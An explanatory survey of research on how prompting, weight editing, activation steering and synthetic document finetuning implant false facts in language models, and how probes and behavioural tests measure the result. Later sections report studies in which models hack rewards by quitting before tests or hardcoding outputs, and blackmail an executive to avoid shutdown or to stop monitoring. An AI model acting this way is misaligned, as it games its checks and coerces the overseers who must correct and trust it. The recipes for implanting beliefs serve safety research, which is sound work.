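# Measuring how editing, prompting and steering change a language model's beliefs

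## Three ways to change what a model says, and what can be measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. People can change its answers by changing the prompt, the weights (the numbers set during training), or the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while it runs). Some do this to correct outdated facts or alter a model's manner. Some AI safety researchers deliberately implant false facts, because controlling what a model treats as true could make it safer. In each case, they need to check what effect the change had.

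Researchers often describe the result as a change in the model's "beliefs". The word is shorthand for the model's tendency to treat a statement as true in its outputs, actions and internal representations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) explicitly uses the word this way, without claiming that a model literally believes anything.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 invented facts in language models. One was that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for a cake. The usual temperature is 350°F. The full version also included frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and the researchers classified it as "egregious", their category for facts that conflict with basic knowledge.

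### From a prompt to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt "Bake the cake at" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what follows as a series of additions. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block transforms what is now at that position. If h is the residual stream after layer l, a the attention block's contribution and f the feed-forward block's, then

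hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

An activation is the vector at one layer and position. Gaperon, a model built on the Llama design, has 32 layers, and each of its residual stream vectors has 4,096 numbers, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one has access to the whole prompt. Many measurements use the activation there for this reason.

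After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the only possible next tokens were "350", "375" and "450", with logits 6, 5 and 2, their probabilities would be 72, 27 and 1 percent. Raising the logit of "450" from 2 to 8 would raise its probability to 84 percent. Any method of implanting the fact has to produce roughly this change at the output.

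### Loss and gradients

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. In the example, the loss on the next token is 0.33 if the text continues with "350" and 4.33 if it continues with "450". A low loss means the model generally gave high probability to the tokens in the text.

A gradient is a list of rates, one for each number that could be changed, showing how fast the loss rises or falls as that number increases. In the three-token example with "450" as the next token, the rate for the logit of "450" is −0.99, so raising that logit by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.1. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates these rates for numbers earlier in the computation, which may be weights or activations.

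The gradient with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, about 70 billion for the main model that Slocum and colleagues edited. Ordinary training computes this gradient on a batch of text and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, which changes the model for every later prompt. To get a gradient with respect to an activation, a researcher holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss on the text would change if the vector at one layer and position changed slightly. In Gaperon this gradient is a list of 4,096 numbers, and using it to change the activation affects only a single run. Ferrando and colleagues describe the gradient with respect to the input vectors as the model's sensitivity to each part of the input. It is only a local estimate, and they note that such gradients can saturate, meaning the slope is nearly flat even though a larger change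 would have a large effect.

### Putting 450°F into the model

The simplest intervention is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F." This leaves the model's weights unchanged. Attention carries information from that sentence to the position where the answer begins, which changes the activations there and makes "450" more likely. The effect lasts only while the sentence is in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues had another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, write the 20 most convincing prompts it could for implanting the false fact, and kept the one that worked best.

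Mechanistic editing instead computes a change to a few weight matrices directly. The approach goes back to ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact. They added noise to the tokens naming the subject, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 statements. Then they restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that site came through the feed-forward blocks.

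ROME treats the second matrix W of one such block as a store of keys and values, where a key vector k stands for a subject and the product Wk is what the model retrieves about it. The edit then takes three steps:

- Compute the key for the subject (here, the best temperature for baking a cake) by averaging the block's internal activation over texts that end with the subject, each with a different random opening.
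- Find a value vector v that makes the model answer "450" when it replaces the block's output. The search follows the gradient with respect to that vector and leaves the weights alone. A penalty keeps the model's general description of the subject from drifting.
- Add to W a matrix chosen so that the new W maps k exactly to v.

The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column vector u times a row vector r. For any input x, it changes the output by u times the dot product of r and x, so the output barely changes when that dot product is small. Meng and colleagues choose r using statistics from Wikipedia text, to disturb the other stored associations as little as possible.

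Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a method derived from this one, with edits of the form "350F → 450F". AlphaEdit first collects keys for a large sample of facts that should stay as they are. It then projects the planned change so that multiplying it by any of those keys gives zero, or very nearly zero, which leaves the output for those facts effectively unchanged. This guarantee covers only the sampled keys, not everything the model knows.

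Finetuning also changes weights, but by further training. Given texts that give the figure as 450°F, training adjusts the weights along the gradient until the model assigns "450" a high probability. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) does this with many generated documents, all written as if the fact were true. In practice the change may again be a low-rank addition to the weight matrices, a technique known as LoRA. Training on the whole body of text determines this addition, whereas mechanistic editing calculates the subject's key and the target value directly.

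Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the weights alone and adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The usual way to build the vector is a difference of means. Take a set of texts in which bakers use 450°F and a matching set in which they use 350°F. Run the model on all of them, record the activation at one layer, and subtract the averages:

d = mean of h over texts with the property − mean of h over texts without it

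During a later run, the researcher replaces h at that layer with h + m·d, where the number m is the steering strength. For example, if the vectors had three numbers instead of thousands, means of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) would give d = (2, 0, −1). Steering an activation of (1, 1, 1) at strength 0.5 would then produce (2, 1, 0.5). A negative m steers in the opposite direction. The subtraction cancels what the two sets of texts have in common but keeps every difference between them, including unwanted ones. If the 450°F texts also mentioned pizza more often, d would partly represent pizza.

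Steering methods differ in how they build the vector. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition uses many (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) takes activations at the final token of each example. It lists truthfulness, refusal and personality among the properties that people have steered, so a single fact, such as an oven temperature, would be an unusually narrow target. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds a vector of length one at layer 40, at every token position. The model always picks its most probable token, so chance does not affect the comparison. A run at strength zero checks that the set-up itself does not alter the answers.

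### Probes, AUC and controls

For some measures, researchers work in the opposite direction and try to recover a property from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples, such as activations from true and false statements, and test it on examples left out of training. A difference-of-means vector can replace the probe and needs no training. Its dot product with the activation is the score.

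Such detectors are usually measured by AUC, or AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and three false ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUC depends on how the cases are ranked and not on the cut-off between yes and no, so it can differ sharply from accuracy. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a model that answered YES every time on a balanced validity test, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent. Yet the gap between its logits for YES and NO ranked valid cases above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. Four worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy to 82 percent.

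A probe's high score needs to be compared with a control, because activations have thousands of dimensions and a probe with that many weights can find patterns that have little to do with the property in question. One control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models reached accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91 on a three-way task, but averaged 0.332, which is chance, with shuffled labels. Another control is to replace the probe's direction with a random one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for probes that distinguish test prompts from ordinary use, and the random directions stayed near an AUC of 0.5 at every layer in all six models.

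Neither control rules out a probe that only detects vocabulary. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore also calls for building the strongest possible classifier from surface differences between the two sets of texts. In *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 500 concepts in two Gemma models, difference-of-means detectors reached an average AUC of 0.942 and linear probes 0.940. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, did nearly as well, at 0.914.

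Steering vectors need controls because a large enough push in any direction will change the output. The standard control is a random vector of the same length. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for analogies raised a combined quality score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of equal length left it unchanged. But random vectors are a weak control. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) also tried vectors with some structure, such as one built for a different task, and scored each vector by how much of a reference effect it produced. In a Llama model translating English to Spanish, the right vector scored 0.824 and none of the others scored above 0.085. In a Qwen model putting verbs into the past tense, the right vector scored 0.544 and the random one 0.175, but three structured comparison vectors scored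 higher than either, between 0.612 and 0.665, so the random control alone would have made the Qwen vector look far more specific than it was.

A method can detect a property well without being able to control it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, linear probes detected concepts well but were almost useless as steering vectors, averaging 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2. Difference-of-means vectors averaged 0.239 and plain prompting 0.894. A probe may rely on information in the activations that the model doesn't use. For this reason, *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that also process images, follows its probes with steering.

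### Four questions

Most measures in this field address one of four questions: whether the model holds the fact, whether the text was in its training data, whether the intervention was too strong, and what else changed. The model's answers are not enough to settle these questions.

Prompting often fails to change what a model believes, because the model may repeat a claim that it represents as false. A model with "450°F" in its prompt, for example, may just be following the prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models often used an implanted fact in their work but abandoned it when challenged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that prompts and finetuning on a persona changed what models said without much change in their internal representation of truth, though deeper character training began to shift it. The internal evidence is mixed, however. Slocum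 and colleagues' standard truth probes classified many prompted falsehoods as true. They also warn that a probe's ability to tell an implanted fact from a genuine one doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the implanted fact, since the training documents may have left some unrelated mark.

Probing a model's internals doesn't always work better than measuring its outputs. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes and measures based on the model's output probabilities scored about the same on ordinary questions. On questions built around common misconceptions, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94, while the output measures scored between 0.44 and 0.64.

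Two interventions may produce similar answers by changing different things in the model. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a changing state and found a small part of one activation that stored a piece of that state. When they altered that part, the model continued from the altered state 80 percent of the time in one version of the task. A steering vector produced the desired next state in 64 percent of cases, but at most 13.4 percent of its energy (its squared length) lay in the part that stored the state.

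It is hard to tell from a model's output whether the model was trained on a particular text. A model may continue a recipe correctly, and with low loss, because it was trained on that recipe or because most recipes are alike.

Excessive steering can also be mistaken for success if the only test is whether the target appears. A model that puts "450°F" in every reply passes this test, but it may have stopped answering the question. As Wu and colleagues increased the strength of their vectors, the model got steadily worse at following instructions with every method they tried.

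Finally, researchers can detect side effects only through the questions they think to ask. Fang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 successive edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The edited model scored 98.9 out of 100 on the edited facts, but its score on facts that the edits should have left alone fell from 89.5 to 67.9.

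## Testing whether an implanted fact is believed

A model that gives 450°F as the best oven temperature for a cake may have learned only that answer. Older tests of knowledge editing mostly checked whether the model gave the new answer, and sometimes checked a few simple logical consequences, but a shallow edit can pass both kinds of test. Someone who believed that cakes bake best at 450°F would also program an oven to that temperature, expect more burns in a bakery and dispute a recipe that called for 350°F.

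Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining, the first phase of training on general text. Belief depth has three properties. Generality means the model uses the fact wherever it is relevant, even indirectly. Robustness means the model maintains the fact when it scrutinizes the fact itself and when others challenge it directly. The third property is that the model's activations for the fact resemble its activations for true statements. Researchers can test generality and robustness from the model's text alone, but they need probes to test the third property.

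The definition draws on philosophical work about when it makes sense to attribute beliefs to something. In *The Intentional Stance*, Daniel Dennett holds, roughly, that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it, along with other beliefs and some goals, reliably predicts what it does. One correct answer is then weak evidence of belief, because belief is a pattern across many situations. The definition also draws on Paul Churchland, who looks for knowledge in the state of a neural network rather than in sentences. Slocum and colleagues look at activations as well as behaviour because they allow that training could make a model act as if a claim were true without believing it.

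### Making the facts

How hard a fact is to implant depends on what the model already knows. Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 false facts into four classes.

| Class | Relation to what the model knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | No training data contradicts it | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Contradicts reports of a recent event, but not basic knowledge | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
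| Subtle | Sounds plausible, but contradicts technical knowledge | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Contradicts basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

The first class is the least informative. The researchers chose surprising real events for it, so even the unedited model treated the false version, in which the event never happened, as likely. The unedited model also declined to answer about half of the open questions on these events, and the finetuned model declined about a fifth. The scores cover only the questions each model answered.

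The four classes are a rough human judgement, but the model's own probabilities support the idea behind them. The researchers gave the unedited model a choice between the true and false versions of each fact and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. This probability predicted how well the fact would be implanted, with r² (the share of variation explained) near 0.6 on most tests. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 were less accurate predictors.

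Synthetic document finetuning then goes through four steps:

1. Write a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, with background, evidence and consequences. This settles questions that the bare fact leaves open, such as whether an inverse-cube law would change the length of the year.
2. Have a language model propose types of document (academic papers, news articles, textbooks), then ideas for each type, then full documents. It criticises and revises each one once.
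3. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. Finetune the model on the mixture with LoRA, leaving the tag out of the loss.

Each document is about 500 tokens long, which makes 20 million tokens per fact. Generating them cost about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5.

Without the tag and the web pages, the model brings up the implanted fact where it doesn't belong. One of the false facts was that the drug Relyvrio had performed strongly in trials and won unanimous approval, and the model could mention it when asked about careers in health policy. The model can learn to expect the subject after the tag instead of everywhere. When the researchers included the tag in the loss instead of leaving it out, the false belief was weaker on some tests.

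They also varied the documents to see what makes a belief take hold. Stating the fact clearly and never contradicting the universe context helped. Realism mattered little, and it made no difference whether the documents attributed the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none. A line at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief weakened belief only in the egregious facts. Belief typically appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the egregious facts needed the most.

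To test the effect of variety, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the low end, the corpus was just paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on it did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse when the fact was only indirectly relevant. This is good evidence that recall and generality are separate, and direct questions alone would not reveal the difference.

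The main experiments implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B and compared SDF with the best of 20 prompts and with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because it links one subject to one object and can't process a whole story, so the researchers had to split each universe context into single-sentence edits. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. In a longer sentence, the activation that AlphaEdit uses as the subject's key also contains information about all the preceding words. Adding more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently improve the results. AlphaEdit's poor results therefore show that it is unsuited to implanting detailed false histories, but they are weaker evidence about the short factual edits it was designed for.

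### Using the fact

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the models three kinds of question. In downstream tasks, the model performs a task where the fact matters, such as writing code for a smart oven. Questions about causal implications concern a consequence of the fact without mentioning the fact itself. For the cake fact, the model might have to recommend temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery. Fermi estimates are rough calculations whose answer depends on the fact through several intermediate steps. For example, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one.

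Models given the fact in their prompt and models finetuned on it with SDF used it in all three kinds of question, though less reliably when the fact was egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests. The SDF result is more impressive because none of the 40,000 articles and textbook passages used for finetuning looks like a programming task with a list of tools. Those documents were all in English, but the finetuned models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

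One of the implanted facts was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should require courses in psychology, the prompted and SDF models answered yes and cited the invented research. The AlphaEdit model gave arguments for both sides and never mentioned the theory.

The sample answers also show how loose the scoring can be. One question asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes combining psychology and finance in the northeastern United States. The SDF model estimated $66 million. The prompted model gave the Fibonacci theory as a reason for growing interest in such programmes, but it estimated $23 million, close to the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which did not use the theory. A judge looking for signs of the false fact would find them in the prompted model's answer,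 although the fact seems to have had almost no effect on the estimate.

The belief rate also depends on whether unclear answers are counted, and Slocum and colleagues leave them out. Suppose 16 of 40 answers fit the false world, 4 fit the real one and 20 could fit either. The belief rate is 80 percent without the unclear answers and 40 percent with them.

### Challenging the fact

The robustness tests build on open questions about the fact by pressing the model to reject it. In one, the system prompt includes the sentence "You were just finetuned on something false" and instructs the model to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model has to identify what is false in a text that agrees with the implanted fact. The third is a debate in which Claude Sonnet 4 spends four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to persuade the model that the fact is false.

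Prompting failed this test. Across the 24 facts, the warning about false finetuning lowered belief substantially in prompted models but only slightly in SDF models. One false fact was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022, by 52 to 48 percent. Voters had in fact rejected it. After the warning, the SDF model still gave the false result and margin, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models gave the true result.

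This is probably because a prompt leaves the old fact in the weights. If nothing else in the conversation bears on the question, a model that merely follows the prompt gives the same answers as one that believes it, so it passes the generality tests. Asking for an answer "according to what you actually believe" distinguishes the two, because the prompted model can fall back on what it learned in pretraining, while an SDF model's weights now favour the false answer.

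A control experiment fits this explanation. When the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that the false facts were true, it kept up the pretence well on direct questions but badly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave up many of the subtle facts and the false recent events, while the SDF model kept them more often. These scenarios are useful because a model that pretends convincingly would pass most behavioural tests. The prospect of harm can make it stop, though a model sufficiently committed to the role might continue.

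The debates are harder to interpret. SDF models often argued back with details from the universe context, while prompted models often gave in. Some of this difference may arise because SDF models were trained on 20 million tokens supporting their position and so had more material to argue from than prompted models, which had only a system prompt. In the Kansas debate, the prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "problematic" but never stated that the amendment had failed.

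The egregious facts gave less consistent results. The model finetuned on the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law applied that law when solving physics problems. Under this false law, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter. But when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, the model correctly identified the law as the error.

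Slocum and colleagues report this split without giving a mechanism for it. Finetuning may add the new law without removing the old one, so that the model's choice between them depends on the question. A physics problem requires a formula, and the recent training makes the inverse cube the more likely one. A request to find an error implies that there is one, and an obvious check is to compare the text with the inverse-square law, which appears throughout the pretraining data. That data contains far less text about the Kansas vote. When the researchers asked the Kansas model what was false in its account, it responded with a quibble about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

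Another test supports this reading. The researchers showed models full descriptions of both worlds side by side and asked which was true. Neither prompting nor SDF produced much belief in the egregious facts in this test. A study using only open questions would have counted the gravity fact as successfully implanted.

Slocum and colleagues found that none of four ways of lengthening a model's reasoning consistently reduced its belief in implanted facts. They implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and then tried four methods: asking for up to 30 steps, demanding more rigorous analysis, telling it to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, and forcing it to use an exact number of tokens. They stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that. The model switched between the implanted fact and the true one during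 its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. In one answer about baking cakes, it noted that 350°F is common advice but settled on the implanted 450°F. These results could mean that the beliefs are deep, but Slocum and colleagues also raise the possibility that nobody has trained these models to use their reasoning to question what they remember.

Arguing against the implanted facts had not worked, but belief in them dropped substantially when a simulated web search returned a full, detailed account of the truth. When the search instead returned the false account to an unedited model, the model came to accept the false facts, and for most classes of fact it did so about as readily as the SDF models returned to the truth. Since a confident search result also overrides genuine knowledge, a robustness score means little unless a genuine fact has been tested the same way.

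### One model for any fact

SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to believe any statement inside a special tag in its system prompt. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains the model on documents that take false facts for granted, as in ordinary SDF, but each document follows a tag containing its fact, and the loss is computed only on the document. The main version, built on Qwen3-8B, used 1,025 facts and almost 500,000 documents.

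A model trained only on the documents asserted false facts at a rate of 0.56 even when the tag was missing, compared with 0.10 for ordinary SDF. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added documents about true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary requests in which the tag was absent, empty or irrelevant.

They also made the test of belief stricter. An answer counts only if it acts on the fact and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning names the tag or the system prompt as the source. An answer containing "the provided facts state" is treated as following the prompt and scores zero. The unedited model scored near zero on every generality test under this rule because its responses nearly always named the source of the fact. Unlike Slocum and colleagues, they keep unclear answers in the total, so rates from the two studies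 aren't directly comparable.

On simple questions about facts that were not in the training data, the belief rate was 0.09 for the unedited model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. Some of these answers may still have cited the prompt, since the rates in an appendix for belief without citation are lower, at about 0.54 for 100 facts and 0.76 for 4,000. Adding documents about the same facts helped less than adding facts. With 40 facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised belief without citation only from 0.28 to 0.32. The model seems to have learned a general habit of treating the tag's contents as knowledge, since memorising individual facts would not explain belief in facts outside the training data.

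The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which makes the test easier. With false claims from two public datasets, belief without citation rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the model did nearly as well as models that had gone through SDF for each fact separately. One tagged fact was that New York City is in the Himalayas and is the capital of Canada, and the test was whether the model would use this when asked for the highest national capital in North America. The model did worse on practical tasks, where it cited the prompt far more often, and on events after its knowledge cutoff, which it attributed to the prompt because it had no memory of them.

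The models again did worse under pressure. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The unedited model, with the false fact in its tag, still asserted the fact after both rebuttals in 0.6 percent of conversations. The prompt-conditioned model did so in 47 percent, which is a large improvement on a plain prompt, but ordinary SDF did better still.

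Sutradhar and Roger then tried to stop the model from citing its prompt. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. An answer scored 1 if it treated the fact as true without naming the source, and 0 otherwise. Belief rates rose, matching ordinary SDF on some tests, and the share of conversations in which the model still treated the fact as true after both rebuttals rose to 55 percent.

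This training rewarded the model for almost the same thing the test measures. Before it, leaving out the source was evidence about how the model treated the fact, because nothing had taught the model to leave it out. Afterwards, the model might still be following the tag as an instruction and have simply learned not to mention it. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge this, and their failed attempts show how poorly the score can track belief. One run reached a belief rate of 1.0 after the model had cut its reasoning to almost nothing, which left it little room to cite anything. They ran the main tests on questions not used in training, but a habit of leaving out the source can carry over to new questions.

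Even without this training, the criterion depends on a judge noticing citations. In one sample, the tag contained the claim that Mark Zuckerberg had invented Python in 2015, and the user asked for a calculation "based on this account". The judge passed the answer as free of citations, although the model's reasoning gave the date "as per the given account".

After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on new facts about 90 percent of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 percent of cases, so most of its apparent belief was tag-following. Because such results leave belief in doubt, Sutradhar and Roger also read the models' activations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. They found little sign that the prompt-conditioned model represented tagged facts as false. It also kept more of its ability to tell what is real than ordinary SDF models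 did.

The method has yet to prove useful for its intended purpose of giving models false beliefs during safety tests. In a scenario where a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the researchers stated in the tag that the situation was real. The trained 27-billion-parameter model blackmailed him in 8 of 120 runs, compared with 13 of 120 without the statement, which is not a clear change. The researchers do not claim that the model believed the situation was real.

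### Later training as a test

All these tests measure what a model says or does after editing. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) examines whether an implanted belief also changes what the model learns next.

Jose and Stastny's experiment concerns reward hacking, which is getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving users or helping with harmful requests. This is called emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting limits it by stating in the system prompt during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but its wider behaviour changes much less. Jose and Stastny wanted to know if an implanted belief could have the same effect without a prompt.

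They generated about 56,000 documents, or about 200 million tokens, describing a world in which developers had come to see reward hacking as a helpful way of finding flaws in their tests. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents using much the same method as Slocum and colleagues. They then ran eleven tests of whether the model believed the implanted view, covering direct questions, indirect tasks, resistance to challenges, and opinions of actual hacked answers. The finetuned model expressed the view more than the original did on all eleven.

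Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning to train the models on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. A model could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its program. The models that learned to hack the tests eventually did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then scored each of them for misalignment by averaging ten measures, including whether it would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a violation.

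The SDF models came out worse than models with no protection. Their four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five unprotected runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The p-value of 0.008 is the smallest possible with so few runs. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack, and the SDF models should have done so too if the implanted view worked like the prompt.

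Part of the gap existed before the models learned to hack. Finetuning on the documents had already raised the blackmail measure from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons the researchers can't fully explain. If we leave that measure out for a fairer comparison, the SDF model starts at 0.298 and the original at 0.265. Learning to hack adds 0.134 to the SDF model's score and 0.033 to the original's, so the SDF model still changes about four times as much.

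SDF shaped later learning in a second experiment, in which Jose and Stastny used about 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems which hack rewards also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Training on these documents alone or learning to hack alone had little effect on the model's moral reasoning, but the two together made it clearly more consequentialist. The researchers conclude that SDF can create a new association more easily than break an old one, such as the link between hacking and bad behaviour that the model picked up in pretraining. They suspect that the first set of documents even strengthened that link.

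Another possible explanation is the content of the documents. Their heroes are AI systems that find a loophole and report it to the developers, whereas the model's hacks in training were silent. A model that fully believed the documents could still regard quitting before the tests as dishonest, and learn from doing it that it was a dishonest model. However, the SDF model rated the actual hacked answers more favourably than the original model did, which is evidence against this explanation. Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better. They also used only one model and one training environment, and the belief they implanted is a value judgement. The 24 facts of Slocum and colleagues did not include any beliefs of that kind.

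There are good reasons to also test the depth of a belief by whether the implanted fact affects what the model learns in later training. Knowledge from pretraining has this effect, so an implanted fact that behaves like that knowledge should have it too. The test is also hard to pass by pretending to believe the fact, because it doesn't depend on what the model says about it. Anyone who implants a belief to influence later training needs to know the result anyway.

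A model's response to later training looks more like a separate property than the deepest level of a single scale of belief. Inoculation prompts steer later learning very effectively, even though prompts produce the least robust beliefs in the experiments of Slocum and colleagues. The SDF model showed the reverse pattern, doing well under challenge but then learning the wrong lesson. Response to later training also seems harder to measure, because the researcher must first work out what a believer would learn, which is easy for a question about oven temperatures but much harder for a view about reward hacking.

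A plain fact would make a cleaner test. Researchers could take the model implanted with the 450°F claim, finetune it on advice from an invented baker who always recommends 450°F, and then ask it how far to trust her on other subjects. A model that believes the claim has no reason to doubt her, while one that only repeats it might learn that she gives bad advice. To compare this with a genuine belief, researchers could run the same test on an unedited model with a baker who recommends 350°F.

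## Reading from activations whether a model treats a claim as true

Behavioural tests rely on what a model writes, but a model could write that cakes bake best at 450°F while its activations still represented the claim as false. Researchers have two main ways to check for this. They can train a truth probe, a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones, or they can use the Jacobian lens to translate activations into words and count how often words such as "false" appear. The two methods have given different results for claims that a model has only read in its prompt.

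### A probe trained on ordinary facts

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on 200 question-and-answer statements, some with the right answer and some with a wrong one. They ran each statement through the edited Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the activation at layer 35 for the final token. Logistic regression, a common statistical method, then found weights that turn an activation h into a probability p that the answer is right:

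p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the vector of learned weights and b is a constant. In the simplest version, the probe classifies an answer as true when p is above 0.5. The probe also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements.

The researchers used the implanted fact only to test the probe. For each fact, they took multiple-choice questions with one option that fits the false version and one that fits the true version, and added each option to the question to make a pair of statements. For the cake fact, these might be a question about oven temperature followed by "450°F" (false) and the same question followed by "350°F" (true). The score is the share of pairs in which the probe classifies the false statement as true and the true statement as false.

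This is a strict standard. If the probe gives 450°F a probability of 0.8 and 350°F a probability of 0.3, the pair counts. At 0.8 and 0.6 it doesn't, even though the probe has classified the implanted answer as true. A low score could therefore mean either that the model still represents 350°F as the only right answer or that it represents both answers as right.

Prompting and SDF both scored high on most facts, with the egregious ones as the main exception. With both methods, the probe classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false. The result for prompting is odd, because prompted models gave up many of the same facts when someone challenged them.

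The probe's training data may explain this. For ordinary facts, the true answer is nearly always the one the model would give, so a probe can score equally well by learning to detect either the truth or the model's answer. A persuasive prompt can make the model favour a false answer. If the probe has learned to detect the answer the model favours in the current conversation, it will classify that falsehood as true, whether or not the model "believes" it in any deeper sense.

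*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* avoids part of this problem by comparing two sets of statements on the same topics, all false by today's knowledge. The researchers gave models the personas of historical figures such as Darwin, who would have believed only one of the sets. Because both sets are false, any difference in their probe scores must come from something other than truth, most obviously what the persona would endorse. The comparison showed that prompted personas barely moved the truth representation, and it is stronger evidence for this than probe scores without it would be.

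### A probe trained to find the implant

Slocum and colleagues then gave the probe a better chance of detecting the implanted facts. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 facts they had not implanted in the probe's data. They trained a linear probe on layer 15 activations to separate true from false statements about 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every subject.

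Adversarial probing adds up to 20 implanted falsehoods, all labelled false, to the ordinary facts used to train the standard probe. The probe can then use anything in the activations that distinguishes these falsehoods. The training examples also include 20 implanted true facts, which the probe would get wrong if it simply detected whether the model had learned a claim from synthetic documents. Without these true facts, the probe caught more of the false facts about events before the model's knowledge cutoff.

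The adversarial probe identified most of the implanted false facts as false. It missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

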